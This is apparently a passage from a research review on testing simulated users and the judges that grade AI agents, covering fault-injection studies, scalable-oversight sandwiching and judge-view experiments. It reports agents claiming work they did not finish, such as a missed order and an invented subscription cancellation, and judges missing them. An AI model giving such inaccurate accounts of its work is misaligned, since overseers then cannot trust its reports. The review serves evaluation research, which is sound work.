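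So none of these outcome checks works for a preference that the agent helped create. If one agent leads the diner to want a river view, another leads them to want a rooftop, and each books accordingly, experimenters can't use an answer key written in advance to tell which did better. Scoring each booking against what the diner wanted by the end wouldn't solve this, because an agent could then do well by talking people into whatever is easiest to book. Experimenters could instead ask the diner a week later whether they were happy with the choice, or show them what the other agent had suggested and see whether they would switch.

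## Whether tests of simulated users catch bad ones, November 2026

A high score for a simulated user means little unless a bad simulated user would have scored lower. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made simulated users worse and checked whether their scores fell. The researchers work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Arena, a company that runs public comparisons of AI models.

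### Ten deliberate faults

Each simulated user was based on a recorded session in which a person worked with an agent on a web app, game, design or similar project. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile of the user, including their goal, requirements, writing style and when they would stop. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent, starting from the real opening message and files. The simulated user could read the text files the agent produced and send up to 30 messages.

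A spoiled replay uses the same session, opening and agent, but the researchers change one part of the set-up, such as the profile or the instructions. They compare replays in pairs because sessions differ in difficulty, and a spoiled replay of an easy session could outscore a normal replay of a hard one. The win rate of a measure is

*W* = (pairs in which the normal replay scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

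Suppose five normal replays score 80, 70, 65, 90 and 60, and their spoiled counterparts score 60, 75, 65, 85 and 50. The normal replay wins three pairs and ties one, so *W* is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. A measure that doesn't react to the fault would get about 0.5. The average drop is 6 points, but a fault counts as detected only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop lies above zero. Five pairs like these can't show that. For measures that describe a whole population of users, the researchers drew 200 matched sets of 100 sessions and required a drop in at least 97.5% of them.

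They applied this to four earlier sets of measures. Three come from studies already described: SimulatorArena, SWE-Together and Sim2Real (the index of similarity to people, from a different Zhou and colleagues). The fourth is *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026). It uses a model judge to check whether each message fits the profile, goal and knowledge given to the simulated user, but doesn't compare the messages with those of real people.

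| Fault | What the simulated user does | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises its work more warmly | None of the four |
| Inherited grudge | Stays dissatisfied with any agent, because the profile treats annoyance with the original agent as a trait | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts and asks for the next item | SimulatorArena |
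| Early stopping | Stops after about half as many messages as the real user sent | SWE-Together |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Wrong goal | Steers the agent towards a similar but different product | VISTA |
| Forgotten requirements | Has no list of firm requirements, only those in the opening message | SWE-Together |
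| Wrong manner | Writes in a contrasting style, such as formal and wordy | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses faults and proposes fixes that the real user would leave to the agent | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Wrong language | Changes language after the opening message | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, VISTA detected five and Sim2Real detected none. The researchers' own suite detected all ten. Together, the first three suites would have detected every fault except favouritism.

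Sim2Real's score of zero partly reflects a harsher test. The researchers used a single index and tested it only at the population level, where the criterion is stricter. In the test of the wrong manner, normal users outscored spoiled ones in 91% of draws, but this still counted as a miss. SimulatorArena's writing score detected approval of broken work in the paired test but would have failed the population test, although the average fall was almost the same. A suite with many measures also has more chances to catch a bad user, because only one measure has to react. The comparison used only VISTA's consistency checks and left out its count of the different agent failures a conversation exposes. That count might have reacted to a user who approves everything.

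Human raters also had trouble with this comparison, picking the spoiled replay from each pair 56% of the time, with half credit for unsure answers. Even when the fault was the wrong language, they scored only 68%, although an automatic check found that the language match fell by 69 percentage points. The raters may not have known what to look for, so their low scores don't show that the other faults were harmless. But the study has no human confirmation that most of the spoiled replays were noticeably worse.

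### Ranking, population and individual

The new suite measures simulated users at three levels. The first tests whether they rank agents in the right order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's later messages as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the work, and an agent's satisfaction score is

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / (all labelled reactions + stops).

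An agent that gets six acceptances, two extensions, three corrections and one stop scores (6 + 1 − 3) / 12 = 0.33. A stop raises the agent's score even if the user has given up. The researchers rank the agents by score and compare this ranking with a reference ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of agent pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

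In the study's application, the reference ranking comes from real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The same judge labels the reactions of both real and simulated users. If it mistakes a weary "ok" for approval, the error affects both rankings and may make them agree. High agreement therefore shows that real and simulated users get similar labels for the same agents, but it doesn't show that the best-ranked agent did the best work.

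This level detected favouritism, but only narrowly. τ fell by 0.04 with the new measure (interval 0.02 to 0.08) and by 0.03 with SimulatorArena's ratings, whose interval just touched zero. When every replay of the favoured agent was spoiled, the new measure was a much better filter than the earlier ones. With a threshold that let through 5% of the spoiled populations, it kept 98% of the normal ones, while the best earlier measure kept 10%. When only a tenth of the replays were spoiled, the new measure kept 4% of the normal populations, no better than chance.

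The population level compares simulated users as a group with real ones. It covers the mix of moves they make, habits such as message length, how they react to the agent's errors, and how much of the task information comes from them. The score for the mix of moves is the overlap between the two groups:

100 × Σ min(*p*(simulated), *p*(real)),

where *p* is the share of messages that make a given move. If real users report a fault in 30% of messages and simulated ones in 50%, and all other messages are requests for more work, the overlap is 30 + 50 = 80.

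The individual level checks whether each replay keeps the original user's goal, requirements and personality. In one session, a person who wanted to start a YouTube channel settled on alternate history as its topic, but in the replay the simulated user chose strange behaviour on the internet. VISTA's goal check and SWE-Together's check of the user's intents gave this replay full marks, while the new suite classed it as major drift.

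But the earlier measures may have been right, because the real user had no topic until the agent suggested alternate history. A profile can also wrongly attribute an agent's choice to the user. In another session, the agent picked two speech models for a voice assistant, and the profile listed them as the user's requirements.

### Faults that raise the score

A simulated user who approves broken work makes an agent look better than it is and hides the difference between good and bad agents. Composite scores built from the SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together measures tended to be higher for populations that included such users. When half of the replays were spoiled in this way, the normal population outscored the spoiled one in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When all were spoiled, the normal population almost never scored higher. A user who accepts everything stays polite, seldom sounds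 frustrated and makes few corrections, all of which can look like good simulation. A developer who used these composites to choose training conversations would keep the ones with the least useful feedback.

Simulated users also do this without being told to. In an unspoiled replay of another request for a YouTube channel, one agent delivered image files for the logo and banner, while a second delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

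The new suite has the same weakness when the fault is partial. With half of the replays spoiled, the normal users scored better on its population-level average in only 26% of comparisons. They scored better in most comparisons (71%) only when every replay was spoiled. This is probably because the normal simulated users complain more than real people do, so a few who approve too readily bring the mix closer to the real one.

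Early stopping had an even clearer effect. It raised the overlap in moves by 18 points on average, and the population-level average rose in every draw. The normal simulated users sent more messages than real people, so cutting them off made their sessions look more realistic. Zhou and colleagues still count early stopping as detected because the individual-level measures changed, though the check on requirements got only 56% of pairs right.

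Such small effects are enough to show that a fault lowers scores on average, but not to identify which replays are bad. The best individual-level measure, which scores personality, ranked a normal replay above a spoiled one from the pool 62% of the time, and a real session above a spoiled replay 90% of the time. The gap suggests that the measure mostly separates people from programs, spoiled or not.

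The perfect detection score also comes partly from the test's design. The researchers chose faults to challenge the three levels and then built measures for those levels. The ten faults leave out known problems, such as inventing facts and falsely claiming to have done something. A fairer test would use faults chosen by another group.

### Six simulated users on real sessions

Zhou and colleagues then scored six simulated users on the same 351 sessions, which cover 348 people and 23 languages. Three use the kind of profile described above, two follow the published designs of SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, and the last is MIMESIS, the model trained to imitate people. The overall score is the cube root of the three levels multiplied together.

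| Simulated user | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena design, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench design, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulated user came first at every level. The SimulatorArena design ranked agents most accurately, with a τ of 0.67 against 0.44 for the profile-based Sonnet 5. The nine agents form 36 pairs, of which the SimulatorArena design put 30 in the right order and the profile-based Sonnet 5 put 26. A difference of four pairs could easily be chance if some of the agents are close in performance. The difference is still a reason not to choose a simulated user by its overall score when the purpose is to rank agents.

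The designs ran on different models, so the table doesn't show which design is best. The profile-based users also have an advantage at the individual level, because their profiles list the goal, requirements and style checked at that level. The simulated user with the highest overall score comes from the same model family as the judge that labels the reactions.

### Checking users against their instructions

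Two other studies check whether a simulated user does what its instructions say, which requires no recordings of real people. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, use twelve yes-or-no checks in four groups: facts, rules, goals and format. A conversation passes a group only if it passes every check in it. The score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates,

4 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*),

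which punishes a single weakness. Three rates of 0.95 and one of 0.35 give 0.665, less than four rates of 0.80.

ARGUS is a simulated user that reuses the agenda of 2007, a stack of goals. A language model adds, removes or changes goals on the stack, and a second step turns the result into a message. With the largest model tested, ARGUS scored 91.3 on retail tasks, compared with 73.1 for the standard τ²-bench user, and 87.0 on airline tasks, compared with 75.1. The agent's success rate rose from 50% to 64% in retail but fell from 47% to 42% in airline, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether the simulated user behaved properly.

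With the other simulated users, 48% to 61% of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the user had failed at least one check, compared with 34% with ARGUS. The judge was the same model as the agent, but a second judge from another developer ranked pairs of methods the same way 92% of the time. Five of the authors also labelled a sample by hand. They agreed well overall but much less on whether the user had followed conditional wishes, such as accepting a keyboard without a backlight only if no better one is available.

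*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model simulating the user, testing seven models on 375 customer-service tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80% depending on the user model. In 24.4% of successful conversations, the simulated user had broken at least one of its instructions.

Their results fill a gap in the τ²-bench error counts, which had no row for leaks. The most common failure was the simulated user giving information before the agent asked, which happened in 480 cases but changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points. The user strayed from its goal in 134 cases, which lowered success by 52 points. Leaks do change what the agent has to do, though, since in successful conversations it made about one fewer tool call when the user had revealed too much.

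Telecom had the fewest errors in the earlier counts but the most violations here. The agent had a 94.7% success rate on telecom tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the simulated user, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%. One simulated customer said he was turning off airplane mode but did not use the tool for it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and it missed some of these failures. Of the 54 telecom conversations in which the user skipped a required action, 23 passed every criterion.

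These checks would detect favouritism only if the judge had the original instructions, because a simulated user told to favour an agent is following its instructions when it does so. Jain and Sandhu point out that the checks also don't measure realism. One of their examples of a leak is a caller who opens by saying "I'm John Smith, by the way" and giving his phone number. Many real customers would do the same, so a simulated user could raise its score by behaving less like a real customer.

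## Using hidden intents to test the judges of agent work

Outside a benchmark, a judge grading an agent usually doesn't know exactly what the user wanted, and neither does a manager who reads the agent's records the next day. In a hidden-intent test, the experimenters do know, so they can test the judge along with the agent. They withhold the intent from both, collect the judge's verdicts and count how many are wrong.

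### Overseers who know too little

AI safety researchers call this kind of design sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 as practice for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In one of her examples, a language model could give better medical advice than most people but worse advice than a doctor, so its ability lies between the two groups. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice from the model without help from doctors, who only grade the results at the end. A method that passes this test might also work on questions that no expert can answer.

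In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. In one of their two tasks, participants had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could question an AI assistant that had the whole story but often made mistakes. Participants got 49% of the questions right on their own, and the assistant got 67% at best. Together they got 77%, below the 94% other researchers had reported for people with no time limit.

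Stored answers took the place of the experts, and a hidden intent can do the same job.

| Role | Reading task | Hidden-intent test |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | The stored answers | The hidden intent *g* |
| Limited overseer | A person with five minutes | A judge who lacks *g* |
| What the overseer judges | The assistant's claims about the story | The agent's result *y* |

The match is imperfect. In the reading task, the missing information was in the story, so participants could ask the assistant for a quotation and then look it up. A judge can check an agent's claims against its records in much the same way, but if the user never mentioned a vegan guest, the guest won't appear in the records. Sandwiching also assumes that the model has information the overseer lacks, but an agent that never questioned the user has no more information about the intent than the judge does. The match is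 closest when the agent asked good questions and the judge sees only the finished work.

The reading experiment was also easier than real oversight. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, and the researchers left out one unusually strong participant from each group of five. Even with the assistant's help, 12% of the answers about the stories were wrong when the group's combined confidence was at its maximum.

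Bowman and colleagues explicitly adopt Cotra's frame. Most work on judges of agents fits the frame without explicitly adopting it. GAUGE, by Bodhwani and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues' study of 451 people who played τ-bench customers both compare people's verdicts with a stored answer, but neither cites Cotra's proposal or the 2022 paper. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) draws instead on mutation testing, in which programmers plant known bugs in software to see whether their tests catch them.

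### What the judge can see

A judge's verdict can be wrong because the judge lacked information or because they used it badly. To separate the two, experimenters can show the same work to judges in three ways:

- In the result view, the judge sees the request *x* and the result *y*.
- In the record view, the judge also sees the conversation *h* and the agent's actions.
- In the intent view, the judge sees all of that and the hidden intent *g*.

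Suppose the request is "book a table for Friday", and the party is two, four, six or eight people, each equally likely. The agent picks a size at random instead of asking. In the result view, any booking has a 25% chance of being correct, so the best a judge can do is say "fail" every time, which is right 75% of the time.

This judge can't tell a good booking from a bad one, though it sounds decent. A better measure is discrimination, the share of failed work that the judge rejects minus the share of successful work that it rejects. A judge that marks everything as failed rejects 100% of both, so its discrimination is zero.

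The record view doesn't help here, since the agent never asked and the records contain nothing about the size of the party. The record view does help if the agent sometimes asks. If the agent asks in half of the tasks, always follows the answer, and guesses in the rest, it succeeds 62.5% of the time.

| What the judge sees | Best rule | Verdicts that are right | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
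| Result | Always say "pass" | 62.5% | 0 |
| Record | Say "pass" if the agent asked, otherwise "fail" | 87.5% | 0.80 |
| Intent | Compare the booking with the intent | 100% | 1.00 |

If a real judge with the record view is right 80% of the time, 12.5 of the missing 20 points come from a lack of information, so no judge with that view could have avoided those errors. The other 7.5 points come from poor judgement, and a more careful judge could have recovered them.

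The possible readings of a real request are rarely equally likely. If most people who book a table want one for two, a judge who knows this can do better than chance even in the result view, and knowing what people usually mean is part of being a good judge. The best possible score is also harder to work out when nobody knows how likely each reading is.

### Satisfying conversations that failed

GAUGE, from September 2026, compares several of these views on customer-service conversations. Besides ranking 25 agents, Bodhwani and colleagues had three people read 150 conversations from τ²-bench and rate each from 1 to 7 for how satisfying the service felt. The raters saw the conversation as the customer would have seen it, but not the customer's private goal, the agent's tool calls or the result of the outcome check.

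The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations (57.5%) that the panel scored 5 or higher. It had failed in 86 of all 150 conversations (57.3%), so 40 picked at random would have included about as many failures. A high rating was therefore no help in identifying which conversations had succeeded. The 57.5% doesn't show that most satisfied customers have been let down, because it depends on how many failures the researchers put in the sample.

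Because these counts cover only forty conversations, the true failure rates of satisfying and unsatisfying conversations could differ by up to about 18 points in either direction. The ratings of all 150 conversations are better evidence. Their correlation with success was slightly negative (−0.15), which makes a strong positive correlation unlikely.

The raters' instructions explain much of this. Bodhwani and colleagues told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Nobody asked the panel to spot failures, so its ratings don't show that people are bad at it. But perceived helpfulness, which sounds closer to success, did no better. Of the conversations the panel rated most helpful, 63% had failed.

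The researchers deliberately handicapped the agent in some conversations. One version stopped after six steps and never completed a task, yet the panel gave it 4.64 on average, compared with 4.15 for the standard version. Each message presumably read like part of a helpful conversation, and the raters had no list of what the customer still needed.

Two kinds of model judge rated a much larger set of about 3,700 conversations. One played an ordinary shopper and saw only the visible messages, while the other played a supervisor and could also see the goal and the tool calls.

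| Judge | What it saw | What it rated | Failures among the conversations it approved | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | Visible messages | How the service felt | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper | Visible messages | How the service felt | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model as supervisor | Messages, tool calls and goal | Whether the agent followed policy and solved the problem | 20.0% | 40.2% |

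Approval by the supervisor halved the risk of failure, but 292 of the 1,460 conversations it approved still failed, even though it could see the customer's goal. Some of these failures may come from mistakes in τ²-bench's answer key rather than the supervisor's judgement. The supervisor also missed failures in the panel's smaller sample. In one, a customer wants all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent reports that both changes are complete, but it has missed an order. The supervisor and the shopper both gave this conversation 7 out of 7, and the panel gave it 5.5. The supervisor had the information it needed to notice the missing order, so this is a failure of judgement.

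Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it sees, not on how capable it is. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the supervisor also answered a different question from the shopper. The shopper might have done better with the same messages if asked whether the agent solved the problem.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that access matters. Its judges assessed 516 pieces of agent work, such as database changes, edited documents and answers to research questions. Some judges only read the record, while others could also search the web or inspect the files and databases the agent left. The judges with this access scored 0.13 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both passing bad work and rejecting good work. But they reached only 0.72, so being able to check the work didn't ensure that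 they checked it well.

### Ranking agents without recognising failures

The supervisor in GAUGE was much better at ranking agents than at judging single conversations. Its rank agreement with the outcome check was 0.94 across the 25 agents. A judge can get many conversations wrong and still rank agents well if its mistakes roughly cancel out across each agent's conversations.

The ranking was least reliable between agents of similar quality, where developers need it most. The supervisor preferred the worse agent in 27 (31%) of the 87 pairs whose success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, but in only two of the 211 pairs that were further apart. The 95% interval for the 31% is 12% to 50%, and random guessing would give 50%.

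The outcome check may itself have put some of these pairs in the wrong order. Each strong agent's success rate has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 5 points. If two agents score 5 points apart, an independent repeat of the check would reverse their order about a quarter of the time. The agents faced the same tasks, though, which should make the comparison somewhat steadier. Bodhwani and colleagues also point out that the judges often disagreed about which pairs to reverse. Of the 60 close pairs that at least one of five sets of ratings reversed, only four were reversed in all five. If errors in the outcome check were the main cause, the five sets should have reversed the same pairs more often.

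Averaging four model judges was no more accurate than using the best single judge, and both were wrong on 27 of the 87 pairs. Letting the judge leave agents unranked when their scores were too close halved the error rate to 15%, but it then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

The shopper's results show that a judge can rank agents well without recognising success. Given one successful and one failed conversation, the shopper rated the successful one higher only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Yet when two agents were more than 10 points apart, it preferred the better one in about 90% of pairs. Stronger models probably write clearer messages and also finish more tasks, so a judge who notices only the writing will still rank them higher. That ranking becomes unreliable once developers choose or train agents by the judge's score, because they could then raise the score by improving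 the writing without the agents completing more tasks.

### Did the people or the answer key get it wrong?

In a survey by Zhou and colleagues, participants who had played the customer said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had scored 0. These participants knew the goal, which should have made them better at spotting failures than GAUGE's panel was.

| | GAUGE's panel | Zhou and colleagues' participants |
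|---|---|---|
| Role | Read someone else's conversation | Played the customer |
| Knew the goal | No | Yes, from a goal card |
| Saw the agent's tool calls | No | Yes |
| Question | How did the service feel? | Did the agent successfully complete your task? |
| Agents | Included deliberately handicapped ones | GPT-5.2 |

The 57.5% is the share of approved conversations that had failed, while the 70.6% is the share of failed conversations that people approved, so the two can't be compared directly. GAUGE's counts allow the second figure to be calculated for its panel too. The panel approved 23 of the 86 failed conversations (27%) and 17 of the 64 successful ones (also 27%). Zhou and colleagues' participants approved 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0 and at most 67% of those with a score of 1. They approved conversations far more often than the panel did, but their approval was no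 better at separating successes from failures, at least by the benchmark's definition of success.

The survey's wording explains a little of this. A participant whose request was against the rules could answer "No due to a policy issue, which the agent clearly explained". The benchmark scored 81% of those conversations as successes, because refusing was correct. If Zhou and colleagues count them among the 33% of passing conversations that people judged failed or only partly successful, some of that 33% isn't a real disagreement.

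The conversations with a score of 0 are harder to explain. If the agent's overall success rate of 63.6% applies, about 180 of the study's 495 conversations scored 0, so people approved roughly 130 of them. Participants may have believed the agent when it said that it had finished, as GAUGE's raters seem to have done with the T-shirts. They could see the tool calls, but few customers would compare those with a list of orders.

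The answer key may also have been wrong, or too strict. The expert review described earlier disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks. If τ-bench's key were wrong as often, and always failed good work, this would explain about 90 of the 130. The original τ-bench may well have a higher error rate, particularly in its airline tasks, but some of the errors such reviews find are undeserved passes.

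*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic checks tend to reject good work. Six experts who study web agents reviewed the goal, the screenshots and the agent's actions for 1,302 attempts at tasks on websites. When the benchmarks' own rules passed an attempt, the experts agreed 84% of the time. But the rules passed only 56% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. A rule may accept one particular listing, for example, when another would suit the user just as well. This result makes it more plausible that τ-bench also rejected good work, but it doesn't show how often, because τ-bench uses different rules.

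A participant's verdict may also differ from the key without either being wrong. If the participant overlooked a wish on the card, the agent could do everything they asked for and still leave the database in a state that doesn't match the key.

All of these probably contributed, but the published figures can't show how much each one did. To find out, experts would have to review the disputed conversations alongside the card, the shop's policy, the agent's actions and the final database. They would also have to record what the participant actually asked for, so that they don't blame the agent for anything the participant left out.

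When GPT-5.1 judged the conversations with the same survey, it rated the agent much higher than people did for how human it seemed, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task. A model judge can therefore be too generous on one question and too strict on another about the same conversation.

### Credit for faults that a judge can't see

Mohammadi built a test in which the labels are correct by construction. A scripted agent correctly handles customer requests, mostly about refunds, in six steps. A program then plants a single fault in a copy of the run, such as skipping the check that the customer is eligible or refunding the wrong amount. The test has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 faults of each of six types. Four of the types leave the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged.

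One judge saw only the request and the final reply, which were the same in the faulty runs as in the correct ones. It therefore can't have detected the faults, although it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in those four types. It flagged certain replies whether or not anything had gone wrong, including those in 33 of the 100 correct runs.

Mohammadi exposes this by pairing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

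Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

Δ was zero on all four types for the judge that saw only the reply. A smaller model, told to check every step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults but, like the judge that marks every restaurant booking "fail", could not tell faulty runs from sound ones.

Mohammadi also varied the view and the instructions separately, which GAUGE didn't do. The table gives Δ for the faults that left the reply unchanged.

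| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge had to see the steps to find faults in them, but its instructions also mattered. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it missed many of the faults it found when told to check each step. The supervisor's advantage over the shopper in GAUGE may likewise come partly from its instructions.

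The judge was worse at detecting faults in the reply itself. In one type, the agent does everything correctly and then adds an invented promise, such as that it has also cancelled a subscription. Even with every step in view, Δ was only 0.18 when the judge had to check each step and 0.26 when it had to judge the reply. When checking each step, it missed 41 of the 50 promises. It discussed the reply in 39 of those cases, but it mentioned the invented promise in only 11 and accepted it each time.

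These results come from one imaginary support desk and two small models that are far behind current ones, so a strong judge might well catch the invented promises. But the zero in the table doesn't depend on the model, because any judge that sees only the request and the reply has the same input for both runs.

The test concerns mistakes in carrying out a clear request. Experimenters could extend it to vague requests by keeping the agent's work fixed and changing the hidden intent instead. A booking for four is right if the user wanted four and wrong if they wanted six, but a judge in the result view sees the same booking in both cases.

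### Verdicts that change with the context

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied what happens when judges of chatbot answers learn more about the user. For example, an answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that only praises antioxidants is a poor one if the user has high blood pressure. The researchers took 3,580 questions from five collections used to compare language models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context, so the researchers had models invent it as follow-up questions and answers about things such as the user's health, expertise or budget.

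Judges then compared answers from pairs of models in three settings. In the usual setting, neither the models nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it, which corresponds to using the intent view to judge the work of an agent that didn't ask. In the third, both had it.

Context changed how often each model won, sometimes enough to reverse which of the two came out ahead. With context, agreement rose by about 3 to 10 percentage points among model judges and by about 3 to 5 among human judges. Judges also cited surface qualities, such as style, 5 to 7 points less often. A judge who doesn't know what the user needs has little else to base a decision on. This fits the behaviour of GAUGE's shopper, which couldn't recognise success but seems to have noticed good writing.

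Higher agreement doesn't show that the judges chose better, though. No real user had the invented needs, and the study has no answer key to show which verdicts were right. When human judges were given context, they also had to check whether each answer met each stated need before choosing the better one. A checklist like this could make people agree more often even if it were wrong.

Malaviya and colleagues also found signs that answers given without context best suit users in rich Western countries. This could hide failures from judges in the result view. If the agent and the judge fill a gap with the same assumption, the judge will approve the work even when the user wanted something else.

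### An experiment on long tasks

None of these studies shows judges the same long piece of agent work in all three views. GAUGE's conversations averaged fewer than nine tool calls, Mohammadi's correct runs have six steps, and Malaviya and colleagues' answers involve no actions. An agent that spends hours on a program or a financial report may take hundreds of steps, and an assumption made at any step can ruin the work. A judge with all the relevant records may still miss the one that shows this assumption.

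An experiment could start with 150 long software and office tasks. Each request would leave out one detail that has two equally plausible values. For example, a request for a sales report might not specify whether to count orders by purchase date or delivery date. Experts would write an outcome check for each value. Other experts would then try to pass both checks, to find any requirements that the checks include but the user's intent doesn't. The agent would do each task twice, with a simulated user who wants a different value each time, producing 300 pieces of work.

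The judges would include people and models from several developers, so that a model's preference for its own family's work doesn't decide the result. Each person would see a given task in only one view. Every judge would answer the same question: how likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this is what the user wanted? They would rate their satisfaction separately after answering, so that researchers can tell whether GAUGE's result depended on its question.

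If *A* is the share of verdicts that are right in a given view, the errors of judges in the record view split into two parts:

1 − *A*(record) = [1 − *A*(intent)] + [*A*(intent) − *A*(record)].

The first bracket contains the errors that judges make even when they know the intent, because of poor judgement or a faulty answer key, and the second contains the errors that disappear once they know it. If judges are right 70% of the time with the record alone and 85% when they also know the intent, each bracket is 15 percentage points. The split is approximate because knowing the intent also shows a judge where to look in a long record. With more patience, a judge might have found the agent's question about dates and the user's answer without knowing the intent.

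Tasks on which the agent doesn't ask about the missing detail let the experimenters check for clues they overlooked. They can pair the same work with either intent without changing anything in the result or record view, so discrimination on these tasks should be zero. If a judge scores clearly above zero, the request or the record must contain such a clue.

If judges are right about 75% of the time and their verdicts are independent, about 300 verdicts per view would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two views. Human judges would need to give 900 verdicts across three views, which would take 450 hours at half an hour each. That is expensive but feasible. The number needed is probably somewhat higher, because the two pieces of work from each task will resemble each other.

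Developers could use the results to decide what to spend money on. If most errors disappear when judges know the intent, it makes sense to have agents ask more questions and record what users want. If most remain, that information won't help much, and judges need more time, better tools or better instructions.

Another group of judges could get the record view and be allowed to ask the simulated user one question. This would bring the experiment closer to sandwiching as Cotra described it, because the overseers would be trying a method instead of only giving a verdict. It would also measure whether a judge can work out what they need to know, which the three views don't measure. For the table on Friday, the right question is how many people are coming, and asking it takes the best judge from 75% to 100%. In a record with hundreds of steps, the judge first has to find the assumption worth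 asking about.
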